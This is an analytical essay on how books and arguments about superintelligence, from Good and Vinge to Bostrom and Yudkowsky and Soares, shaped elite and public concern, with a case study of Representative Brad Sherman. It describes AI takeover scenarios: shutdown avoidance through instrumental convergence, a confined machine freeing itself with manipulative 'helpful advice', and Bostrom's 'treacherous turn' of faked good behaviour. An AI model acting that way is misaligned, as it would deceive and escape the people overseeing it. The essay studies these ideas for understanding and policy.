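# How books and arguments about superintelligence shape public and elite concern about advanced AI

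## What the arguments say and how their influence can be measured

Superintelligence usually means a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build one. Since the 1960s, a small number of writers have argued in books, essays and open letters that such a machine could escape human control, and that this could lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. These writers call such a threat an existential risk. The two best-known books on the subject are *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

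These texts have reached the general public and an elite, meaning here the company heads, funders, senior researchers, lawmakers and officials whose statements or decisions affect AI directly. Some of the company heads run frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Lawmakers now discuss the loss of control over AI in open hearings. But AI systems have also become far more capable in the meantime, and campaigners and companies have spent money to influence what people think of them. Crediting a book with a change of opinion therefore requires knowing what the book argues and what would count as evidence that it persuaded someone.

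### The shared argument

The texts differ in tone and in confidence, but most of them rest on the same five steps. Each step has a standard objection.

1. Machines may come to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. The human brain is a physical system that evolved under tight limits of size and energy, and nobody knows of a law of nature that makes it the best possible one. Sceptics answer that high scores on tests and well-defined tasks may never add up to the general competence that people show in the world, so that present methods could stall short of it.

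2. Machines that are good at AI research may then improve themselves or design better successors. Each gain makes the next one quicker, and ability could climb very fast, a process that writers call an intelligence explosion. Against this, research also needs chips, electricity and slow experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

3. Ability does not guarantee good goals. This is the orthogonality thesis: in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, much as a superb chess program can play for the win and for nothing else. The usual reply is that possibility in principle proves little about real systems, which learn from human writing and human correction and may pick up roughly human values on the way.

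4. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown. A system will usually get further with its task if it has more money, computing power and influence, and it will get nowhere once somebody has switched it off. Writers call this instrumental convergence, and it requires no hatred or fear on the machine's part. Critics object that the reasoning fits only a system that pursues long-range goals consistently, and that engineers may be able to build very capable machines that do not.

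5. People must therefore solve the control problem (how to ensure that a machine more capable than its makers does what they intend) before such a machine exists, because a machine that can resist correction leaves no second attempt. Opponents point out that engineers made earlier technologies safe by watching them fail and repairing them, and that weaker AI systems should offer many chances to do the same.

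The second step, a fast rise in ability, matters less than its fame suggests. If ability rose slowly over twenty years and the third and fourth steps held, people could still lose control at the end. A fast rise mainly leaves less time to notice trouble. The fifth step turns the argument into a demand on governments. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made that demand to US senators on 6 December 2023, at a closed series of meetings that the Senate's majority leader had convened. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. In the discussion, he also rejected the objection that problems can be repaired as they arise, saying that the approach of the last fifty years would not work for the systems now on the way.

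### Forms of influence

A reader can accept one of these steps without accepting the rest, so describing influence requires more precise terms than agreement or disagreement. Four terms from political science and communication research are useful.

Agenda-setting is influence on which subjects people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. In April 2023 the Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, brought the whole chamber together to hear two MIT professors explain AI, which put the subject before every member and left the conclusions to them. (The account comes from a colleague who praised him for it two days later, Sherman (2023), in *Issues of the Day*.)

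Framing is influence on how people understand a subject once they are thinking about it. A text can spread an idea without persuading people of the conclusion it draws from that idea. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opened a hearing in January 2026 with the premise of the intelligence explosion, that AI works to improve other AI. He concluded that the United States must win a race with China in which "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). Yudkowsky and Soares start from much the same premise and conclude that nobody should run the race at all.

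An elite cue is a signal from a trusted or prominent person that others use instead of judging an argument themselves. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, gave graduates such a cue in June 2026 when he told them that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed a letter calling AI an existential threat (Brad Sherman's office, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026).

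An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs and vocabulary and whom decision-makers rely on for advice. Bourgon's invitation to the Senate forum, whose topic that day included "alignment" and "doomsday scenarios", is an example of the Senate consulting such a network. Books can have a strong influence through advisers who have read them, even if no senator has.

### What researchers can count

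Seven kinds of evidence are available, and none of them measures persuasion and reach together.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | How many copies people bought, and when | Whether buyers read the book or changed their minds; bulk orders inflate the figure |
| Citations | Which later writers found the text worth discussing | Agreement, or any reach outside the citing field |
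| Media counts | How much attention the press gave a text or subject, week by week | What audiences took from it, or whether a product launch drove the coverage |
| Endorsements | That a known person will put their name beside the text | When and why that person came to the view |
| Quotation in hearings | That the text reached a lawmaker or an aide by a certain date | That it moved the lawmaker, or will affect a vote |
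| Surveys | What share of a group gives a certain answer at a certain time | Why they hold the view; wording can shift the answers |
| Experiments | Whether reading a text changes answers, compared with a similar group that did not read it | Whether the change lasts, or would occur among people who choose their own reading |

Only experiments directly test whether a text changes people's views. Because researchers randomly assign who reads the text, it probably caused any later difference between the groups. But company heads and senators rarely take part in experiments, so researchers mostly rely on the public record of what these leaders said and when.

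Language models have made that record cheaper to search. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look up every current member of Congress's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), how much they worry about existential risk, and how much competition with China shapes their view. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. Claude found no substantial statement for 151 members, so the results describe only the members who talk about AI. A commenter who works in policy raised the more basic problem that a politician can express concern about a danger and vote against every bill that addresses it. The method is good for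 finding dated statements, which are needed for the hardest problem in this area.

### The attribution problem

The attribution problem is the difficulty of telling whether a text changed someone's view or whether that person merely cited it, having already held the view or come to it because of events. If a senator quotes a book and calls for regulation the next day, the book may have changed her mind, but she may equally have held the view for ten years and quoted the book to support it.

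Prior belief can make a book look more influential than it was. People buy, praise and quote books they already agree with, so some of a book's admirers held its views before reading it. Researchers can check for this by looking at what those admirers said before publication. Often the earlier belief has no obvious source in any serious text, and popular film is a strong alternative explanation. At a hearing on 25 June 2025, some months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip of *The Matrix* to warn of rogue AI and of China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

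A common cause can also make a book seem influential. Visible progress in AI can frighten readers, increase sales of frightening books and prompt lawmakers to speak out at the same time, even if the books had no effect on the lawmakers. A congressional roundtable on 16 April 2026 looks like an example. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes a discussion that "took a turn toward the existential" amid fast-moving events in which technology plays a central part. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, carries the same report. The worries included federal workers who feed government data to chatbots, pornographic images in a real person's likeness, and military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. The first two don't depend on a theory of superintelligence, and the third is a fear that AI will be too scrupulous.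 To separate a text's effect from that of events, researchers can compare people who encountered the text with similar people who did not, over the same period. If concern rose equally in both groups, the text probably added little.

Paid promotion is the remaining alternative explanation for an argument's influence. Money buys advertising, bulk orders, conferences and staff to brief congressional offices, and where one funder pays for all of these, a rise in citations may track the budget more closely than the quality of the argument. Both sides make this accusation. On his office's page for one of his bills, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Brad Sherman accuses the AI industry of "spending a lot of money to convince us that AI is benign". Researchers can test this explanation by tracing who paid for what and seeing whether the attention outlasts the spending. Even a clear record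 of payments would not settle the matter, because an advertisement can bring a book to a reader whom the argument then convinces.

### Brad Sherman and the book

By mid-January 2026, Sherman had held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing. According to a viewer's rough transcript, he recommended the book, said its title told it all, and complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised. Some of the book's supporters saw this as a clear success.

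The occasion was probably the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), the hearing on 14 January that Mast opened with his remarks on the race. Sherman sits on the committee, but its notice lists the three witnesses (Matt Pottinger, Oren Cass and Jon Finer) and not what members brought, so the identification rests on timing. *What Washington Says About AGI* was inspired, by its author's account, by the sight of Sherman with the book, and the forum's podcast, LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), dates the post to 16 January, two days after the hearing. The fit is good, but an official transcript that mentions the book would be better evidence.

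His concern long predates the book. On 17 May 2000 he raised "engineered intelligence" on the House floor, meaning intelligence beyond the human level produced by either computer or genetic engineers. He proposed a national commission and said his staff had warned him that he would look weird. In a keynote to a healthcare technology conference on 10 December 2007, he called engineered intelligence more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons (Sherman, 2007, *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*). He said more intelligent computers would help to create still more intelligent ones in "a positive feedback loop", which is the second step of the argument. He added that the last time a higher intelligence appeared on Earth, things went badly for the Neanderthals.

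The version of that speech on his website is marked "Updated October 2013" and cites an article from the spring of 2008, so some of its sentences may be later than 2007. His prepared statement for a subcommittee hearing on 19 June 2008 already includes its central points, the feedback loop and the Neanderthals. *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's official record of the hearing, prints that statement with his floor speeches from 2000. He submitted much the same text to the House Science Committee in 2019 (Sherman 2019, in *Engineered Intelligence*).

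So the book cannot have given Sherman his fear of superintelligence, which he had already voiced in public for a quarter of a century. He may not even have read it. On 6 June 2000 he cited another book on thinking machines, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and told the House that he had not had a chance to read it but found the title interesting. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that earlier book, may be more likely to have influenced him. Kurzweil testified at the House Science Committee's 2003 hearing *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, from which Sherman took his forecast of machines beyond human intelligence in roughly 25 years.

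His timeline did change. In April 2023, a month after the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, he still told the House that the issue would not affect anyone until the second half of the century. The page for his bill, written after the 2025 book came out, cites a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years. Altman's forecast and three years of improvement in AI models explain that shift at least as well as the book does.

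The bill is the best evidence that the book's authors, if not the book, had some effect. It would fund research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to monitor for and prevent self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems. Sherman's office says he developed it in consultation with Soares. But the core of the plan predates the book. In the 2023 speech, Sherman asked for 10 percent of AI research money to go to preventing and monitoring "self-awareness, volition, and ambition". Soares may have helped turn that earlier proposal into a bill, or he may have advised on a bill that Sherman would have drafted anyway. Dated drafts would help show which happened.

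A change of vocabulary is easier to see. On 18 June 2026 Sherman offered two amendments to a bill before the House Rules Committee. One, Sherman (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is a statement of opinion on research to control AI and uses words he had long used, including "self-awareness" and "ambition". The other, Sherman (2026), a second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* time-stamped 43 minutes later, lists as warning signs "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy", "shutdown avoidance" and "instrumental goal presentation" (apparently a slip for "preservation"). These are the terms of instrumental convergence and came from the specialists, but it is unclear from the wording whether they reached Sherman through the book, Soares or another adviser.

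Sherman does not seem to have accepted the step that those terms describe. In the 2007 speech he was reassured that a machine may be intelligent without being ambitious. He said his washing machine did not mind if he turned it off, while his pet mouse seemed to. If instrumental convergence is right, he was wrong to be reassured, because a capable machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. Four days before he offered the amendments, he told UCLA's graduates that the most powerful computers yet built "don't seem to care if you unplug them". In the same address he pointed them to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

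## Early warnings and who heard them, 1965 to 2013

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast Sherman borrowed, was one of several writers who described machines more intelligent than humans decades before anyone could build a machine that held a conversation. By 1993 much of the argument was in print, including the idea of an intelligence explosion and the difficulty of confining such a machine. Few officials or members of the public took it up. The period is a useful comparison for the later books and letters because the arguments existed before capable AI did.

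### Good and Vinge

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) puts this near the start of its timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, described how machines could come to outstrip people. In a book chapter, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

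I. J. Good put the idea in the form that lasted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

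Good's paper argued for building an ultraintelligent machine. It began by claiming that human survival depended on building one early, and most of it was about memory, meaning and information retrieval. Later writers rarely mention this. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book on AI risk, Barrat complains that they almost always quote the passage on the intelligence explosion without the opening sentence or the proviso about control.

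Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note for a computing award in 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. His former assistant gave Barrat a copy only after Good died, so the retraction could have influenced almost nobody for about a decade.

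Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was gloomier from the start. He first published the idea in a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would then stop working.

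Vinge quoted Good, proviso included, and objected that Good had not followed the idea to its disturbing consequences. He then went through the obvious safeguards:

- Physical confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.
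- Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.
- A legal ban would only ensure that someone else got the machine first.

He thought human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the worst. He hoped at most to influence the starting conditions, partly by improving how people and computers work together.

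Vinge's keenest readers included members of the Extropians email list, who hoped that technology would carry people past ordinary human limits. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects posts from the list's two-week debate about the essay, which Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined. Nick Bostrom moved in similar circles. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of him, traces *Superintelligence* to ideas he had met two decades earlier as a transhumanist. Vinge's audience was tiny, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were both interested in his subject in the 1990s, went on to write the two best-known later books about it.

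### Bill Joy and the press

Bill Joy had a far larger audience. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer company, and *Wired* made his essay the cover story of its April 2000 issue. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to autumn 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar about whether people would merge with robots. Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but this time it came from someone he respected.

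Before *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was published, Kurzweil gave Joy part of the book, which Sherman later cited in the House. It described a utopia, but Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger. The passage that troubled him most was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though Joy did not know this when he first read it. It predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

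Joy's account is unusually good evidence that a book changed an influential reader's view, because he says when he read it and what he had thought before. But the book pushed him in the opposite direction from the one Kurzweil intended, and technical news also influenced him. Joy had worried publicly about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) in 1989. He stopped when physicists persuaded him that it might not work soon, and started again in 1999 when a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical.

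His argument differs from the five-step one and makes no use of an intelligence explosion. He was concerned with robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because all three could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". He argued that a small group could do enormous damage with the new technologies, since they would require mainly knowledge rather than the rare materials and large facilities needed for nuclear weapons. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought enough for an intelligent robot and, soon afterwards, a robot species. He feared that these robots would outcompete and displace people.

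Joy rejected defensive technology as too slow and at least as dangerous as the threat. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaty that followed. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories as well as military ones, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report violations.

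The press responded at once. The *Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper, asked the novelist Robert J. Sawyer for a reply and printed it on 16 March, according to Sawyer (2015), in *Bill Joy, 15 years on*. In October a local New Jersey paper was still explaining the controversy to its readers, under a headline about whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator* (Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*). Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, report broad coverage, including in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They counted 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003.

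They suggest that Joy's essay may have contributed about as much to that growth as the boom in research did. The figures cannot separate the two effects, because the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in the same year. The launch was widely covered, and universities competing for the initiative's money had reason to publicise their own work. The count also leaves out articles that discussed Joy's intelligent robots without using the word "nanotechnology".

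Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid compared Joy to the people who had forecast paradise or ruin from nuclear power. They wrote that he could see the technology thundering towards society but could not see any controls. Other critics of the essay said that self-replicating nanobots were physically impossible, or that nobody could stop the research. Bennett and Sarewitz judge that the scientific criticism kept Joy's scenario out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology after the initial flurry of debate. They also suspect, though they admit this is speculation, that scientists had a motive for rejecting the scenario. If such machines were possible, there would be a strong case for giving up some research, which most scientists found unthinkable. The rebuttals they describe are mainly about nanobots, and showing that nanobots cannot work does not answer a worry about intelligent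 machines.

### A clause in a nanotechnology law

Governments did not relinquish nanotechnology. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports that American federal spending on it rose from $270 million in 2000 to $960 million in 2004, and describes officials and business leaders worried about falling behind Japan, Europe and China. Even Christine Peterson, the president of an institute founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, told a House committee that failing to develop it would "amount to unilateral disarmament". Joy's own efforts had been modest by the time he published. He had raised the issues at two events sponsored by the Aspen Institute and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences study them.

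Some of the concern reached US law in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, signed on 3 December 2003. The act lists "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns that the national programme must consider. It also ordered a one-time study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, with self-replicating machines and AI among the topics. Both provisions appear in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018). They call for research and consultation but don't limit what anyone may build.

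Fisher and Mahajan connect the AI wording with the fear that Joy had made famous. But Bennett and Sarewitz, who spoke to the staff who drafted the bill, say the wording reflected the concerns of a single representative, whom they do not name. Sherman is the obvious candidate, because he had raised the subject on the House floor in May 2000 and drew on Kurzweil's testimony at the 2003 hearing that led to the clause. Joy's essay had appeared two months before Sherman's floor remarks and may have prompted him, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

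Joy had less influence on the wider commitment to study social effects. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* traces that commitment to plans made before the government founded its nanotechnology initiative and modelled on a similar programme within the Human Genome Project. The research received little money. Bennett and Sarewitz put it at less than 0.4 percent of the federal investment in the initiative's first four years.

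### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the AI profession

At that hearing Kurzweil predicted that computers would exceed the capacity of the human brain, and that people would make almost any product for "pennies per pound" (Kurzweil, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*). His bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with far more powerful ones by 2045. The book presented superintelligence to many readers as good news, but it also gave a chapter to the dangers. There Kurzweil answered Joy, accepting narrow restrictions but arguing that broad relinquishment would sacrifice enormous benefits and drive research underground.

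Yudkowsky was also hopeful at first. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, to build a superintelligent machine quickly, but within a few years he had decided that building it safely was the harder problem. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an academic volume that Bostrom co-edited, warns readers not to assume that a machine will share human motives. Its argument is close to the one he and Soares published in 2025. He also wrote hundreds of blog posts on reasoning and AI, which attracted the readers who formed the LessWrong community.

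The AI profession considered these fears and mostly rejected them. In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers, which met at Asilomar in California. In their interim report of August 2009, the members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and suggested telling the public how unlikely they considered the radical outcomes. The *New York Times* covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which probably led many readers to believe the opposite of what the panel had concluded.

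### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

The strongest response came from people who wanted to build the technology. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has said in interviews that *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book that had frightened Joy, persuaded him around 2001 that human-level AI could arrive within decades. The book helped lead him to a career in AI, but he also saw the danger. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

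The Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran from 2006, helped DeepMind's founders find funding. Legg and Hassabis spoke there in August 2010 and, at a party at Peter Thiel's house, met Thiel, an investor who had financed the institute. His fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

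These are participants' recollections, most of them published years later, and founders may embellish. The link to the funding is still fairly convincing, because it depends on a meeting at a known event rather than on anyone's memory of being persuaded. It is much less clear whether DeepMind would have existed without the writings. Hassabis had designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience with the aim of building AI, and he might have found another investor.

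### Why so few people listened

Early warnings about superintelligence probably drew little attention mainly because AI was weak at the time. Vinge predicted in 1993 that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" until hardware approached the power of the brain. Joy wrote that intelligent machines had always seemed very far off to him because computers so clearly could not think, and his worry about nanotechnology rose and fell with what physicists told him was practical. Nobody had built a self-replicating nanobot in 2000 either, yet newspapers covered the threat, which counts against this explanation. But nanotechnology, unlike superintelligence, had a large federal programme, which gave reporters a running story and Congress a bill to amend.

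A lack of academic standing explains less about why some warnings were ignored. Good was a distinguished professor who, according to Barrat, earned more than his university's president, yet his warning about control went largely unnoticed. Joy held no university post, but his record as an engineer made him hard to dismiss. Academics may well have taken Yudkowsky less seriously because he had no degree, but the AAAI panel was sceptical of the idea itself.

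The lack of organised promotion explains the cases of Good and Joy better than Yudkowsky's. Good set out the idea in a few publications between 1959 and 1965 with no organisation to promote it, and Joy built none to press for relinquishment. Yudkowsky's institute had a conference, a website and a wealthy donor, and used them to reach founders and investors, but it did not alarm the public or Congress. In 2023, after ChatGPT, the institute's chief executive took much the same argument to the Senate. By then the institute also had more money and allies, so better AI cannot explain all of the change in the argument's reception.

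## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014

In 2014 the argument reached many more influential people. Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in Britain that July, and by the end of 2015 Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman had all recommended it. In the same period, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter on making AI safe, and Musk and Altman founded OpenAI. Some of this would probably have happened without the book, because Musk was already worried and AI was improving quickly. The best evidence that the book changed an influential person's mind comes from the head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation. He had publicly criticised the case for AI risk in 2012, and later named the book when he explained why he had changed his view.

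### What Bostrom added

According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a long book about existential risks of every kind. Bostrom was working on that book around 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into its own file. Few of its main ideas were new. Good had proposed the intelligence explosion, and Vinge had used the analogy of a prisoner who talks his way out. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, and Yudkowsky had written about all of these ideas for years. In Khatchadourian's judgement, Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas".

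The academic form mattered because academics had avoided the subject. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that it had belonged to cranks, popular media and science fiction, and that serious people did not want others to confuse them with crackpots. A scientist or an executive could more easily cite an Oxford professor's book from a university press than a series of blog posts. The book was also full of doubt. Bostrom wrote that many of its points were probably wrong and added in a note that he didn't know which ones. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books that came before it. (Brundage joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford the following year, so he was a sympathetic reader.)

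Bostrom also made "the control problem", "the orthogonality thesis" and "instrumental convergence" standard terms in the debate, and introduced the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, a machine that is still weak may behave well because good behaviour earns it more freedom, then stop once it is strong enough that nobody can correct it. If that can happen, a long record of good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that the machine will keep behaving well. This is a response to the objection that engineers can learn to control powerful systems by practising on weak ones. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review for a US Air Force journal, Berke thought the vocabulary useful to both sides because it let them address the same questions.

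One example is Bostrom's equation for how fast a machine's intelligence would rise:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom called the point when the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do the "crossover". Suppose that, well past this point, the system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If it rises faster than that, progress slows.

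Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the equation cannot predict an intelligence explosion. But it does make it easier to say where people disagree, as three objections that Brundage collected show:

- The economist Robin Hanson denied that one project could apply enough of the world's effort. Intelligence, he argued, is a name for doing many mental tasks well with many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it, and innovation is spread across many groups.
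- Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, questioned whether effort has the effect that the equation gives it. She found surprisingly little evidence that the amount of money spent on a technology determines how fast it progresses.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thought recalcitrance might rise steeply. He suggested that research could hit a wall of complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

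The book was much weaker on what to do. Bostrom proposed that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage complained that Bostrom hardly said which technologies to slow, or how. A reader who accepted the whole argument could therefore decide to fund research, call for regulation, or build superintelligence before somebody worse did. Altman went on to call for regulation and then, in the same year, to try to build it first.

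### The endorsements of 2014 and 2015

The best-known warning from scientists in 2014 came out before the book. On 1 May the *Independent* printed an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted the article, which credited Good and Vinge with the idea of runaway self-improvement. It preceded Bostrom's book by two months, although Khatchadourian lists Hawking among the physicists who "echoed" Bostrom's warning. Bostrom could still have influenced the four men through his earlier papers, and they named his institute as one of the few places that studied the problem.

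Musk's worry about AI also predated the book. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company partly to keep an eye on the technology, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. At the start of August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, adding that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A day or so later he wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". The book may have sharpened his view, and it seems to have given him the word "superintelligence". But his recommendation probably helped the book more than the book increased his concern.

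Gates spoke after Musk. In a Reddit question session on 28 January 2015, he said that he was concerned about superintelligence, agreed with Musk, and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. In March he recommended Bostrom's book at a conference in China, where, Khatchadourian reports, he asked how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". His first statement named Musk and not Bostrom, so he may have been responding partly to an elite cue and read the book afterwards, but he may also have read it months earlier.

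Celebrity is a weaker explanation for the change among AI researchers. In 2009 the profession's panel at Asilomar had been sceptical of the whole subject. In early January 2015, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico where Bostrom spoke to AI developers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Instead, the meeting led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

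People could sign that letter without agreeing with Bostrom. It says that AI could bring huge benefits and that researchers should make sure AI systems do what people want, but it does not mention superintelligence or extinction. A longer accompanying document on research priorities does cite Bostrom and discuss the control of very capable systems. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, signed the letter, though he has consistently dismissed the fear of machines taking over. The letter is good evidence that AI safety had become a respectable research topic, but not that the signatories expected a catastrophe.

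Progress in AI is the obvious alternative explanation. Between the two meetings, researchers had made neural networks (programs that learn from examples) work far better than most had expected. Khatchadourian reports that on a common image-recognition test, people had an error rate of about 5 percent and Google's network had one of 4.8 percent. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that getting a computer to describe the content of a picture would take at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Such results could make powerful AI seem closer even to researchers who had not read Bostrom.

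But AI progress cannot fully explain the endorsements *Superintelligence* received. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* made much the same argument to general readers in 2013 without comparable endorsements, and AI changed too little in the nine months between the two books to account for the difference. Bostrom's position, publisher and acquaintances seem likely to have helped, although a comparison of two books is weak evidence.

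Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and academics applied for it. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute helped to evaluate the proposals, and Brundage reports that a centre under Bostrom received $1.5 million of the money. Musk, who had endorsed the book, therefore paid for more research by its author, and the university later counted some of that research towards its claims for the book's impact.

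### Altman's blog post and the founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued from instrumental convergence, though he did not use the term, and compared the machine to people washing their hands, who bear the bacteria no ill will. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

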